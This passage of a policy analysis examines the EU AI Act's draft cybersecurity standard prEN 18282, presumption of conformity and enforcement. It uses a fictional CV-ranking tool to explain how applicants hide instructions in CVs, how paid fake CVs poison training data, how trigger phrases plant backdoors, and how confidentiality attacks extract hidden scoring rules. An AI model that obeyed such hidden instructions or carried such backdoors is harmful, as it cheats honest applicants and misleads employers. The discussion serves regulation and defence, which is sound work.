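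In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation. According to Adach (2026), *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, the proposal includes new rules on transparency, inclusivity and the accessibility of standards. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that it also aims to cut the average time for making a standard from six years to four. These aims could conflict, and in CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, the consumer association warns that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, so the regulation is unlikely to affect the first edition of prEN 18282.

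Only a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Anyone else who finds a fault has to persuade a member state or the Parliament to object, or wait for the next enquiry.

### Does industry expertise weaken the requirements?

Critics say that well-resourced technology companies dominate the process. These companies could weaken a security standard without acting in bad faith. Suppose Working Group 5 discusses a test for CV-ranking tools in which a laboratory hides text in 200 CVs, and a tool fails if more than four of them rise in the ranking. The vendors' experts know that their tools would fail. They object that four is an arbitrary number, which is partly true, and suggest that each provider set and document its own limit. Nobody else in the group has the data to show that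 four is achievable, so the group accepts the suggestion, and the standard describes what vendors already do.

The rules for writing the standards also favour the regulated firms. The consensus requirement gives determined objectors a good deal of power, and the Commission's request ties the standards to accepted good practice, much of which is what those firms already do.

Capture could also make a standard too demanding. A large vendor with its own team of testers might welcome an expensive procedure that its smaller competitors can't afford. The *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which SBS published with two other business associations on 3 December, calls for stronger representation of small and medium-sized enterprises in the standardisation system.

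The Commission replies that this work needs highly technical people with industry experience, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It has a point, because a committee without practitioners would probably write several rules that cause problems in practice. For example, an outsider might propose that the tool reject every CV with invisible text. An engineer who has run such a tool would know that software often adds an invisible text layer to scanned documents to make them searchable, so the rule would reject honest applicants.

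But deciding how much protection is enough takes a judgment about acceptable risk as well as knowledge of which controls work in practice. The engineer can say what it would cost to reduce successful attacks from ten in 200 to four, but her employer has a stake in whether applicants should have to put up with ten. Academic researchers and independent testers also have practical knowledge, since they regularly attack such systems. Paying more of them to take part seems a better remedy than excluding the vendors.

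There is no public evidence that companies have weakened prEN 18282. When the Commission reviewed all the AI drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems it found was the level of detail in the technical requirements. Industry capture could explain this, but so could inexperienced drafters or an immature field. Pouget and colleagues doubt that JTC 21 can set numerical limits like those for lead in food, because AI systems are too varied and there is too little experience with them. The best way to tell these explanations apart would be to see who asked to remove which test, but the confidentiality rules prevent that.

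Standards still seem likely to drift somewhat towards existing practice, and the drift would probably be worse in a standard for the most capable general-purpose models. Only a handful of companies have defended the weights of a frontier model, and outsiders can't check what those companies say about it unless they are given access. By contrast, many firms sell recruitment software, and a researcher can buy a copy and attack it.

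## Claiming the presumption of conformity, and its limits

The presumption of conformity applies automatically under Article 40 of the AI Act when a provider complies with a standard that the Commission has cited, but only for the legal requirements that the standard covers. The limit on coverage will probably cause the most trouble in security.

### From citation to coverage

A standard brings no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it. Following a published standard that hasn't been cited may be good evidence of careful work, but an authority doesn't have to accept it. The Commission cites a particular edition, such as EN 18286:2026, so a corrected second edition brings no presumption until it is cited too. In the meantime, the first edition normally still brings the presumption, even if it has faults.

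The provider then has to apply all or part of the standard. The amended Article 40, reproduced on the page *Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables* of EU AI Act, an online edition of the law, also gives the presumption to systems that conform to "parts" of a cited standard. The vendor of the CV-ranking tool could follow the clauses on doctored inputs and poisoned data but use its own method against confidentiality attacks. It would then have to show that this method is good enough. The vendor claims the presumption by listing the harmonised standards it has applied, in full or in part, in the technical documentation that Annex IV of the Act requires.

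Under Article 40, the presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". The table in Annex ZA shows which clauses of the standard cover which requirements. One row might match the part of Article 15(5) on data poisoning with a clause on checking training data. If no row lists confidentiality attacks, the vendor gets no presumption for them, even if a clause elsewhere in the standard addresses them.

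Annex ZA can also overstate what the standard covers. Suppose it lists the whole of Article 15(5), but the clauses deal with only three of the five attacks and weaknesses named there. The better reading is probably that the presumption extends only to those three, because Article 40 depends on what a standard covers, not what its drafters believed it covered. But the vendor could reasonably argue that it extends to all of Article 15(5), and a court might have to decide. It is safer for the Commission to catch an overbroad table before citing the standard.

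### What an authority has to show

The shift in the burden of proof matters most when the vendor's evidence is weak. The authority can act on that weakness alone unless a presumption applies, in which case it needs some evidence of its own.

The easiest way to defeat the presumption is to show that the vendor didn't follow the standard. If the standard requires a test with 200 doctored CVs and the vendor's records show only 20, the presumption never arose and the vendor must prove conformity without it. This works only if the standard is specific, because if the clause requires only "suitable testing", the vendor can say that 20 CVs were suitable.

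It is harder to show that the tool breaks the law even though the vendor followed the standard. An inspector might hide instructions in applicants' photos and find that half of those applicants move up the ranking. She would then have to argue that the tool lacks an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, even though the Commission judged the standard good enough to satisfy the Act. A single successful attack would not prove this, because the Act doesn't require a system to withstand every attack.

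The Act provides for this situation. Article 79 requires a national authority that restricts a non-compliant system to indicate whether the non-compliance is due to a shortcoming in a harmonised standard. If another country disputes the measure and the Commission upholds it because of such a shortcoming, Article 81 requires the Commission to review the standard's citation. Article 82 also allows an authority to act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, so the presumption does not make the CV tool immune from enforcement.

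### A breach through the server

Suppose the Commission cites a cybersecurity standard with the same scope as the draft prEN 18282, which leaves out conventional security, and a vendor follows every clause. An attacker then breaks in through a web server flaw for which a patch has been available for six months, copies 40,000 CVs and moves three applicants to the top of a shortlist.

The vendor still has the presumption of conformity, but it doesn't help here. The presumption covers the tool's resistance to poisoned data and doctored CVs, neither of which the attacker used, and it never covered the server.

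The Act still covers the server. Article 15(5) requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its outputs, and moving applicants up a shortlist alters them. The vendor therefore has to prove that its server security was appropriate. It could cite a general information security standard it follows, which may impress the authority but creates no presumption under the AI Act. Either way, the vendor would have difficulty explaining the six-month-old patch.

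The copied CVs are slightly different, because copying alters nothing. The copying may still fall under Article 15(1), which requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity in general terms, but EU data protection law is the more obvious basis for a case. A standard cited under the AI Act creates no presumption of conformity with that law.

| Event | Does the presumption reach it? | Who has to prove what |
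|---|---|---|
| An applicant hides text in a CV (not part of this breach) | Yes, if Annex ZA lists the requirement and the clauses deal with it | The authority must show that the tool is not resilient enough |
| The attacker alters the shortlist through the server | No | The vendor must show that its server security was appropriate |
| The attacker copies the CVs | No | The vendor or the employer must show appropriate security, mainly under data protection law |

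An employer who bought the tool because it "conforms to the European cybersecurity standard" might be surprised by the second row. The vendor's statement would be true and anyone could check the standard's scope, but few buyers are likely to do so.

### What the first citation covers

The quality management standard, EN 18286:2026, is the only real example so far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July and describes it as a standard for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. The Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The European Parliament's research service mentions no restriction in its account of the standard.

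Even without a restriction, the citation is narrow. While the standard was still a draft, Adam Leon Smith explained that it was meant to cover Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. This includes procedures for design control, testing, data management, incident reporting and record-keeping, and a clear division of responsibilities among staff. The vendor of the CV tool can use the standard to show that it has a proper procedure for testing each new version. The citation has no bearing on whether the tool withstands hidden text, which falls under Article 15.

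A quality management system that follows this standard doesn't earn a presumption of conformity with the whole Act. A vendor could reasonably think it does because, as Smith points out, "quality" in the standard means compliance with the whole Act. Article 17 requires the system to set out how the vendor will meet the requirements that harmonised standards don't fully cover, which for now include all the cybersecurity requirements.

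It is not entirely clear that Article 40 gives a presumption even for Article 17. Its main rule for high-risk systems refers to the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which ends at Article 15, whereas Article 17 is in Section 3. In its 2025 standardisation request, the European Commission likewise described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, although it also requested a quality management standard. However, a paragraph of the amended Article 40 on joint compliance with other product laws mentions a presumption for both sections, which suggests that the legislators assumed one existed. An authority seems unlikely to contest the presumption for Article 17 after the Commission has cited the standard, but a well-advised competitor might.

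The vendor's presumption of conformity has little practical effect yet, because the duties for Annex III systems don't start until December 2027.

### Refusing, restricting and withdrawing a citation

The Commission has to cite a standard without delay if the standard satisfies the requirements it aims to cover. It can't refuse just because it would have chosen a different test. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission accepted that it may not interfere with technical content as long as the procedure was lawful and the content matches the Act. Whether the content matches is largely a matter of judgement when the requirement is as vague as an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity.

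For most product laws the Commission can use outside consultants to assess standards. For the AI Act it decided to rely on its own staff, mainly in the AI Office, with support from the Joint Research Centre. They work from a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Several of its criteria bear directly on security:

- The text should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
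- Tests should be reproducible, and suitable for showing in an objectively verifiable way that a product meets the law.
- Requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

According to Smith, the ban on arbitrary choices rules out even letting a provider select from a list of controls, as the information security standards ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 do. A clause that lets each vendor set its own limit for successful attacks should fail for the same reason. The checklist therefore gives some protection against such a compromise, which vendors might push for in a working group.

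The criterion on products suits the CV tool but would be awkward for a frontier model, because the protection of model weights depends heavily on the company, for instance how many employees can access the files and how it guards its buildings. EN 18286 is also about organisations and the Commission cited it, so the criterion can't be absolute. Anyone applying the checklist to a standard for general-purpose models would still have to rethink the criterion first.

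The Commission can cite a standard with a restriction instead of citing it in full or refusing it. It did so in January 2025, in Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138, for the EN 18031 standards on the cybersecurity of internet-connected radio equipment. It withheld the presumption of conformity where a device lets its user do without a password. Manufacturers could use the rest of the standards straight away instead of waiting years for a new edition. A restricted citation could also be useful for prEN 18282 if CEN and CENELEC publish it with known gaps.

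A restriction can also change who must assess a product. For biometric systems, such as facial recognition, Article 43 lets providers assess their own systems only if they have applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications. Where the Commission has restricted a standard, an outside body must assess the restricted part. Vendors of recruitment software assess their own systems in any case, so the restriction would affect only the burden of proof.

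Under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, *Formal objections to harmonised standards*, a member state or the European Parliament that formally objects to a standard must explain in detail why the standard doesn't entirely satisfy the law. They can object before or after the Commission cites the standard, so a government that finds a useless test in the cybersecurity standard needn't wait for citation. The Commission consults a committee or other experts before deciding, then announces the outcome on its *Notification system* web page.

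The presumption continues to apply while the Commission considers an objection to a standard. If the Commission withdraws the standard's citation, vendors lose the presumption but are not automatically in breach. They then have to prove by other means that their products comply.

### Standards in court

In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), which the Ombudsman cited against the Commission, the Court of Justice also settled the legal status of harmonised standards. An Irish builder had used crushed stone supplied by Irish Asphalt under a youth centre in Dublin. Pyrite in the stone made it swell, cracking the floors and ceilings. The builder sued Irish Asphalt, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice about the harmonised standard for such stone.

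The Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference, even though a private body wrote it, and that the Court could therefore interpret it. If the CV vendor and a national authority disagree about what a clause on testing means, a national court can likewise refer the question to the Court. Judges may then have to decide what counts as a "suitable" set of doctored CVs.

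The Court also limited how far a standard protects a manufacturer. The presumption that the stone was fit for use did not bind the Irish court when it applied ordinary sales law, and a party to a contract dispute could rely on proof other than the standard's test methods. The case concerned an older law on construction products, but the reasoning probably applies to AI too. An employer could sue the CV vendor for selling an insecure tool, and the vendor couldn't win just by producing its test results.

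After the judgment, the European Commission revised its template for standardisation requests and wrote guidance for officials who check standards. It also moved citations from the notices section of the Official Journal to the legislation section, which is why EN 18286 has its own numbered decision. As the Commission controls harmonised standards more closely, it becomes harder for it to deny responsibility for their defects.

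### Other routes to a presumption

EU law offers three ways other than harmonised standards to obtain a presumption of conformity for cybersecurity. The European Commission's FAQ calls the presumption unique to harmonised standards, but this is right only as a comparison with the Code of Practice.

Under Article 41, the Commission can write its own technical rules, called common specifications. Following them creates a presumption of conformity, just as following a cited harmonised standard does. The Commission may write them only if it first asked for a harmonised standard and the request failed, for example because nobody accepted it or the standard was late. It must also have no reason to expect that a suitable standard will be cited within a reasonable period.

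For high-risk systems, the missed deadline of August 2025 meets one of these conditions, but prEN 18282 is so far along that the European Commission could hardly say it doesn't expect the standard to be cited. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans for common specifications and preferred to fill gaps with guidance, which does not give a presumption of conformity. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment.

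Article 41 explicitly extends to general-purpose models, but the Commission can use it only after a request for a standard has failed, and it hasn't made one for these models. Even if it wanted to write binding security rules for frontier models quickly, it would first have to ask CEN and CENELEC for a standard and wait for them to refuse, run late or deliver something inadequate. The rules would also be less voluntary than a standard, because a provider that didn't follow them would have to justify that its own solution was at least equivalent.

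**Cybersecurity certification.** Article 42(2) gives a presumption of conformity to high-risk systems with a certificate or statement of conformity from a scheme under the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, if the scheme's reference has been published in the Official Journal. As with standards, the presumption applies only to the Article 15 requirements that the certificate or statement covers. The first such scheme, EUCC, is designed for products such as chips and smart cards and would be a poor fit for testing whether a CV tool follows instructions in hidden text.

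In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act. CADE's *European standards bodies push to keep cybersecurity certification tied to EU standards* reports that CEN and CENELEC support the reform, but want certification schemes to rely on technical specifications from ENISA only as a last resort. The standards bodies have an interest in that position. ENISA's specifications could still be a useful fallback for AI, where the standards bodies' own work has run years late. But a new scheme wouldn't help the provider of a frontier model, because Article 42(2) applies only to high-risk systems.

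Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system that meets that law's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of the AI Act. The manufacturer must still demonstrate in its declaration of conformity that the system reaches the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act. Proper software updates therefore don't exempt the manufacturer from addressing data poisoning.

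This route would have helped more with the server breach, because the Cyber Resilience Act deals with ordinary software flaws. But whether it applies depends on how the vendor sells its tool. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the new standard covers cloud services where they support a function of a product. A CV tool that employers install and that relies on a server would probably qualify, but one they use only through a website may not count as a product under the Act.

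The first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act came out on 18 November 2026 and sets out general principles. More than 30 others are in preparation. The law's main duties are due to apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's duties for Annex III systems. A vendor planning to use this route would have to be ready for the Cyber Resilience Act slightly before its main duties apply.

| Route | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models |
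|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard (Article 40) | Yes, but no cybersecurity standard cited yet | Yes in law, but no known request |
| Common specifications (Article 41) | Yes, but none planned as of February 2026 | Yes in law, but only after a standardisation request has failed |
| Cybersecurity certification (Article 42(2)) | Yes, as far as the certificate covers Article 15 | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act (its Article 12) | Yes, if the system is a product under that law | No |

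The 2026 amendments added a different kind of relief for AI in regulated products. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Commission may limit certain AI Act requirements where the law for that product already gives equivalent protection. A lift manufacturer, for example, would then have to prove compliance with fewer requirements, without needing a presumption. This provision gives no such relief for general-purpose models, so a harmonised standard remains the only practical way for their providers to obtain a presumption.

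### How a weak standard could become entrenched

A provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk currently has to show that its security is adequate. Under Article 55(2), it may rely on the Code of Practice or demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to conform, and the AI Office has to prove otherwise.

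Suppose the standard requires a written policy on access to model weights, a named manager and an annual review, but no test of whether an employee could copy the weights unnoticed. A provider has all the documents, but 300 of its engineers can download the weights. Today the AI Office could ask why that is adequate, and a poor answer would count against the provider. With the standard in place, the provider could respond with the policy and the last review. The Office would then have to find out about the 300 engineers itself and explain why the arrangement was inadequate despite the standard.

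The AI Office would also be arguing against its own institution, the Commission. A national authority dealing with the CV tool can blame a bad standard on Brussels, but for frontier models the Commission would both cite the standard and enforce the duty, and the AI Office would probably have assessed the standard before citation. To win, the Office would more or less have to admit that it had approved an inadequate standard. It could not start the formal objection procedure either, since only member states and the Parliament can do that, although it could presumably persuade a government to do so.

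Fines would also become harder to impose. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider of a general-purpose model only for an intentional or negligent infringement. A provider that had carefully followed a standard published in the Official Journal would have a good defence against either charge.

A weak standard might even displace stricter requirements in the Code of Practice. Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on the Code only "until a harmonised standard is published", so if the Code were more demanding on some point, its signatories could argue that the standard had replaced it. Replacing the standard would require a new edition and another citation, unless the Commission withdrew the first citation.

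The main counter-argument is that Article 55(1)(d) would still require adequate cybersecurity, whatever the standard contained, and that the presumption is rebuttable. The AI Office could still demand documents and evaluate the model. If it had a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it could require the provider to reduce that risk under Article 93, without first proving a breach. The Commission also has to prove an infringement before it fines anyone, with or without a standard, so the burden of proof may shift less than one would expect from the wording.

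This answer is convincing when the Office already has strong evidence. If a thief published a provider's weights and investigators found that he had used a shared password, no standard would protect the provider for long. The answer is less convincing when security is mediocre but has not yet failed. Most supervision consists of asking questions and judging the replies, and a weak standard would give every provider an acceptable reply. Article 92 also defines the Office's power to evaluate models in terms of access to the model, so it is uncertain how far inspectors could test the networks and buildings where the weights are kept.

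The danger arises only when a standard is both weak and broadly cited. If Annex ZA of the imagined standard listed only the documentation of access rules as covered, the provider would still have to prove that its protection against insiders worked. The Commission could achieve the same result with a restriction, as it did with passwords for radio equipment. Providers would rightly object that a standard covering so little gave them hardly any legal certainty, but the lack of certainty would also give them a reason to support tests that cover more.

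## Applying the draft cybersecurity standard to an AI system

A provider that uses prEN 18282 first describes its AI system. It then looks for weak points and likely attacks, decides which risks matter, chooses measures against them and tests those measures. Finally, it puts together a file of records that an authority can inspect. Clauses 6 to 12 of the draft each cover one of these steps, and Clause 5 sets out the framework that connects them.

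CEN-CENELEC's free sample of the draft contains the contents list, the introduction, the scope and part of the definitions. The requirements appear only in the paid version, so the account below follows the draft's public headings and definitions. The CV-ranking example, including its measures, figures and test, is fictional, and the draft's actual requirements may differ from it.

The introduction sets out four principles for interpreting the rest of the standard. Principle 1 applies the standard to high-risk AI systems but lets providers of other systems use it too. Under Principle 2, the standard complements other duties, such as data governance and human oversight, but does not replace them. Principle 3 allows alternative measures in some cases, which is important for testing. Principle 4 states that no provider can eliminate every risk, so a successful attack doesn't by itself show that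 the provider ignored the standard.

### Describing the system and its risks

Clause 6 covers the system's circumstances and assets. The draft uses "circumstances" for short-term conditions and "environment" for long-term factors, though the two will often be hard to distinguish. Suppose the vendor downloaded an open language model, fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 30,000 CVs that recruiters had rated, and now sells the result to employers as an online service. A hiring campaign that triples applications for a month would be a circumstance, while the cloud platform that hosts the tool would be part of its environment.

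The vendor then lists its assets, meaning whatever an attacker might want to copy or change. For the CV tool, these include the rated CVs, the downloaded model, the fine-tuned weights, the model's written scoring instructions, the incoming CVs and the rankings. Annex D of the draft lists AI-specific assets. It is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard has to apply it, whereas Annexes A to C only give guidance. This should help an auditor, who can compare the vendor's list with Annex D and ask about anything missing.

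Clause 7 covers vulnerabilities and Clause 8 covers threats. A vulnerability is a weakness, and a threat is something that could exploit it. In the example, the vulnerability is that 6,000 of the 30,000 rated CVs come from a data broker and nobody at the vendor checks whether the people in them exist. The threat is that a private college pays someone at the broker to add 300 fabricated CVs of its graduates, all with top ratings. Both clauses have a sub-clause on linking threats, vulnerabilities and measures. If the vendor links these properly, an auditor can start from the unchecked CVs and find the measure that deals with them.

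Under Clause 9 the vendor decides which risks are relevant, and the draft contains two definitions that could lead to different answers. Its general definition of risk, taken from the AI Act, combines the probability of harm with its severity. Its definition of cybersecurity risk, adapted from the Cyber Resilience Act, covers loss or disruption from an incident affecting the AI system. A poisoned CV tool keeps running and employers keep paying for it, so a vendor that looked only at loss or disruption might rate the risk as low. But if the tool ranks 400,000 applications a year, a poisoned version will rank about 100,000 in three months, and some honest applicants will lose interviews to the college's graduates. The draft's introduction mentions harm to safety, health and fundamental rights, which suggests that the vendor should count those applicants' losses too.

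The last part of Clause 9 covers risk acceptance and connects the security work to the provider's overall risk management. The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risks, according to the scope published by the Greek standards body, ELOT. A vendor with lenient criteria could presumably accept the poisoning risk and never choose a measure or run a test for it. It would help an auditor to read the list of accepted risks before the test results.

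### The five attack types

The draft defines the five kinds of attack or weakness listed in Article 15(5) in more detail than the Act does. A provider needs these definitions to work out which measures apply.

In the draft, **data poisoning** includes tampering with training data and with data that a finished system looks up while it is running. If the CV tool consults a database of job descriptions to decide who fits a post, tampering with a description there is also data poisoning, even though no training takes place.

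**Model poisoning** covers changes to the model, its training process or ready-made components. The usual aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a specific trigger sets off. The draft also defines a related attack in which malicious code hidden in a model file runs when someone loads the file.

**Adversarial attacks**, which the draft also calls model evasion, use adversarial examples. The draft defines these as inputs with a small change that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour, such as artificial noise that misleads an image recognition system. The applicant's line of white text does not fit this definition well, because a sentence of instructions is not obviously a small change. It better fits the draft's category of indirect prompt injection, where an attacker embeds instructions in a document that the system later processes. In direct prompt injection, the attacker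 openly gives the instructions to the system.

The measures against prompt injection may be in sub-clause 10.3, on adversarial attacks, or in 10.6, on threats related to generative models. In the contents list of DIN's German edition, 10.6 and Clause 11 start on the same page, so 10.6 takes up less than a page. Prompt injection is arguably the most likely attack on a CV tool built on a language model, since any applicant can try it for free. Unless 10.3 covers it as well, the draft gives it surprisingly little space.

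**Confidentiality attacks** include reconstructing training data from the tool's outputs (model inversion), finding out whether a particular person's CV was in the training set (membership inference) and querying the tool to imitate it (model extraction). The draft also includes extracting the hidden instructions that steer a model, which for an applicant would be the scoring rules.

A **model flaw** is a weakness in the model's design, configuration or implementation, rather than an attack. The CV tool might score long CVs higher than short ones, so padding a CV would raise its score as effectively as hiding text in it. The draft defines a flaw as a weakness "that is exploited", but adds in a note that flaws exist independently of attacks. It would be better to drop the reference to exploitation, because a vendor can only prevent harm from a flaw by finding it before anyone exploits it.

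### The grid of measures

Clause 10 is the longest part of the draft. It has five sub-clauses for each of the five attack types, 25 in all. They are headed prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control, the same verbs as in Article 15(5).

The draft defines a detection measure as one that identifies an attack or an attempted attack. Security specialists usually call any safeguard a control, but the draft calls safeguards "measures" and uses "control" only for those that limit the consequences of an attack over time. In ordinary security usage, responding means acting quickly to stop an attack, and resolving means removing its cause.

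The vendor might fill in the row on data poisoning like this, with the college's 300 fabricated CVs in mind:

| Sub-clause | Illustrative measure |
|---|---|
| 10.1.1 Prevent | Buy data only from suppliers that can document the origin of each CV, and check a digital signature on every delivery |
| 10.1.2 Detect | Before each training run, compare the ratings for each college with those in 2,000 CVs that the vendor's own staff have verified |
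| 10.1.3 Respond | Stop the training run. If the poisoned version is already in use, go back to the previous one and warn employers |
| 10.1.4 Resolve | Delete the supplier's batch, retrain without it and repeat the security test |
| 10.1.5 Control | Have recruiters regularly review a sample of low-ranked CVs, so that a skewed ranking doesn't settle every case |

Each of these measures can fail. A digital signature shows that nobody changed the file after the broker signed it, so it doesn't help if the bribed employee works for the broker. The comparison by college would catch the 300 CVs if they all named one college, but might miss a subtler attack that favoured an unusual combination of skills. If both fail, the recruiters' review still gives some honest applicants a chance. With a plain list of safeguards, the vendor could concentrate on prevention, but the grid requires it to plan for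 attacks that prevention doesn't stop.

The grid works less well in some cells. Once someone has extracted a person's CV from the tool, the vendor can't take the information back, so "resolve" can only mean preventing the next leak. The 25 cells also fill only about 11 pages, less than half a page each, which leaves room for a few requirements but little detail on how they differ between a CV tool and a medical device.

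Existing guidance can help fill the cells. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* discusses cryptographic mechanisms and dataset analysis as ways to protect data integrity, which correspond roughly to the signature check and the comparison by college. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* covers poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model stealing and data extraction, and separates defences that improve the model from those that don't depend on the particular model. In its request, the Commission tells the drafters to take ETSI's work into account where appropriate.

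The public document closest to the draft is probably OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a free 383-page guide to securing AI systems. OWASP is a non-profit community of software security practitioners. Rob van der Veer, who founded the project, is also co-editor in Working Group 5 and official liaison to CEN and CENELEC, according to an OWASP conference biography. In *OWASP's role in standardization*, van der Veer (2025) told the OWASP board in February that the guide's security framework had gone into the AI Act standard, that the working group had approved the text, and that the Commission and EU countries were being consulted on it.

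The guide is still a poor substitute for the draft. Ten months after that message, the drafters were comprehensively rewriting the standard to address the Commission's criticisms, and nobody outside the committee can tell how much of the OWASP material remains. A vendor could also use the cybersecurity guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, which sets out applicable measures for each requirement, but following either guide gives no presumption of conformity.

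### Testing and record-keeping

Clause 11 has separate headings for poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, and exploitation of the model or algorithm. Another heading covers "life cycle triggers", presumably events, such as retraining, after which a provider must test again. Under ETSI's AI security standard, EN 304 223, retraining on new data counts as deploying a new version and requires new security tests, according to AI News. If prEN 18282 works the same way, a vendor that retrains every three months will also have to test every three months.

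For the fabricated CVs, the vendor could run a test in four steps:

1. Before starting, the vendor writes down a pass mark. On average, the name of the college may change a CV's score by no more than one point out of 100.
2. A tester replaces 300 of the 30,000 training CVs with fabricated ones from an invented college, all with top ratings.
3. The vendor runs its normal checks on the data and fine-tunes a copy of the model on whatever remains.
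4. The tester gives the copy 500 pairs of CVs that are identical except for the college, and calculates the average difference in score.

Suppose the checks remove 210 of the 300 fabricated CVs and the average difference is 2.4 points, so the tool fails. The vendor makes the checks stricter and tries again with a new set of fabricated CVs, because reusing the old set would only show that the checks catch those particular CVs. This time the checks remove 290 and the difference falls to 0.6 points, so the tool passes. However, the stricter checks also flag more genuine CVs, which staff have to review by hand.

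A test's result also depends on how much the attacker knows, and the draft has a sub-clause on this for adversarial testing. An applicant who knows nothing about the CV tool has to guess which hidden phrase will raise the score, but one who knows which open model the vendor started from can download it and try thousands of phrases. A tool that withstands the first applicant may still fail against the second, so a test report is hard to interpret if it leaves out what the attacker knew.

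Sub-clause 11.8 covers composite and red-team testing. A red team is a group of people who attack a system much as a real attacker would, without a fixed script. It might poison the CV tool's training data so that the model responds to a certain phrase, then put that phrase in a CV. This is more realistic than testing each attack alone, but the results are harder to compare between vendors. If a red team finds nothing, the tool may be secure, or the team may have had only two days and little experience. For the result to mean much, the standard would have to specify things like the team's time, skills and access.

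Clause 12 requires documentation of each earlier step, including the threats, risks, measures and tests. It also covers the instructions for use. In the example, the vendor would have to use these to tell employers to review low-ranked CVs, since it can't do that for them.

A good record of the poisoning test would contain the version of the tool, a digital fingerprint of the training data, the fabricated CVs, the pass mark with its date, the results of both runs and the change made between them. An outsider with access to the tool and the data could then repeat the test. A poor record would contain only the words "poisoning resistance tested, result satisfactory", a date and a signature. Whether an auditor can reject it depends on how precisely the draft specifies what the vendor must write down. Detailed records also help after an incident, and EN 304 223 requires an audit trail partly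 so that investigators can work out whether someone poisoned the training data.

### How testable the draft is

A simple way to judge a standard's testability is to ask whether two competent auditors, working separately on the same tool, would reach the same verdict.

The draft's scope is encouraging because it promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a security goal. The drafters had this aim from the beginning, since the same sentence appears in the original project proposal, which the British standards body BSI published on its website as *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems*. The sentence is missing from the project summary on DIN's website, though that summary may be abridged. Clause 11 also requires verification and testing, and its last sub-clause, 11.9, covers acceptance criteria, which is where pass marks would belong.

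In the contents list, sub-clause 11.9 shares a page with the sub-clause on red-team testing and the start of Clause 12, so it is less than a page long. That is probably too little space to set pass marks for five attack types in uses as different as recruitment, medical devices and law enforcement. More likely, it requires providers to define their own acceptance criteria, perhaps with some conditions. Two auditors could then agree that the CV tool had met the vendor's one-point limit, but they couldn't determine from the standard whether one point was strict enough. A competitor that set itself a ten-point limit could pass too.

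That would satisfy the Commission's request only in a narrow sense. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) requires standards to include, where applicable, testing procedures, "objectively verifiable criteria" and practical methods to assess compliance. Anyone with the data can objectively verify whether the score difference was below one point. But the law requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, and a limit the vendor picked for itself doesn't show that the level is appropriate.

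The drafters could fairly reply that the Commission didn't ask for much more. On accuracy, it requested tools and metrics to measure certain systems against "suitably defined levels". On cybersecurity, it asked only that standards cover all elements of Article 15(5) and take due account of the Cyber Resilience Act. The Commission also accepts specifications based on processes or methods, and wants standards to offer a range of technical options for the manufacturer to assess. A standard that told vendors how to test but not what result to achieve might roughly meet that request, though an outside auditor would want more.

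Principle 3 is a more serious problem. It lets a provider replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with an alternative, if the provider can justify the choice in its technical documentation. Suppose the CV vendor decides that the poisoning test is too expensive because it requires fine-tuning the model several more times. Instead, an employee reads 500 of the training CVs and finds nothing suspicious. If 300 of the 30,000 CVs are fabricated, a random sample of 500 would contain about five fakes, and a well-written fake looks like any other CV. The vendor could still write a plausible justification based on cost and proportionality, and an auditor would have to dispute that justification without a test result to examine.

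Some flexibility is justified because defences against attacks on AI change quickly and don't suit every type of system, and a rigid standard might oblige vendors to use a technique that no longer works. The legal weight of Principle 3 is uncertain, because the introduction to a European standard isn't supposed to contain requirements or permissions. But the draft states that users need to interpret and apply the whole document in line with its principles, so a vendor would cite Principle 3. The working group could keep the flexibility and close most of the loophole by requiring any alternative measure to pass the same test as the measure it replaces.

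Another, less weighty objection is that Annex B only recommends organisational controls, namely an AI management system, good software engineering practice and the inclusion of AI in the company's information security management, so a vendor could skip all three. But the Commission's checklist favours requirements on the product over requirements on the company, and Clause 10 may contain some organisational duties, since the draft defines a measure as a "technical or organisational action".

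The draft has no normative references, so it doesn't require anyone to follow another standard. Vendors don't have to buy more documents, and the Commission had asked the drafters to avoid chains of references. But this also means the draft can't use an established test method from elsewhere, so everything an auditor needs to know about testing has to fit into Clause 11, which is less than four pages long.

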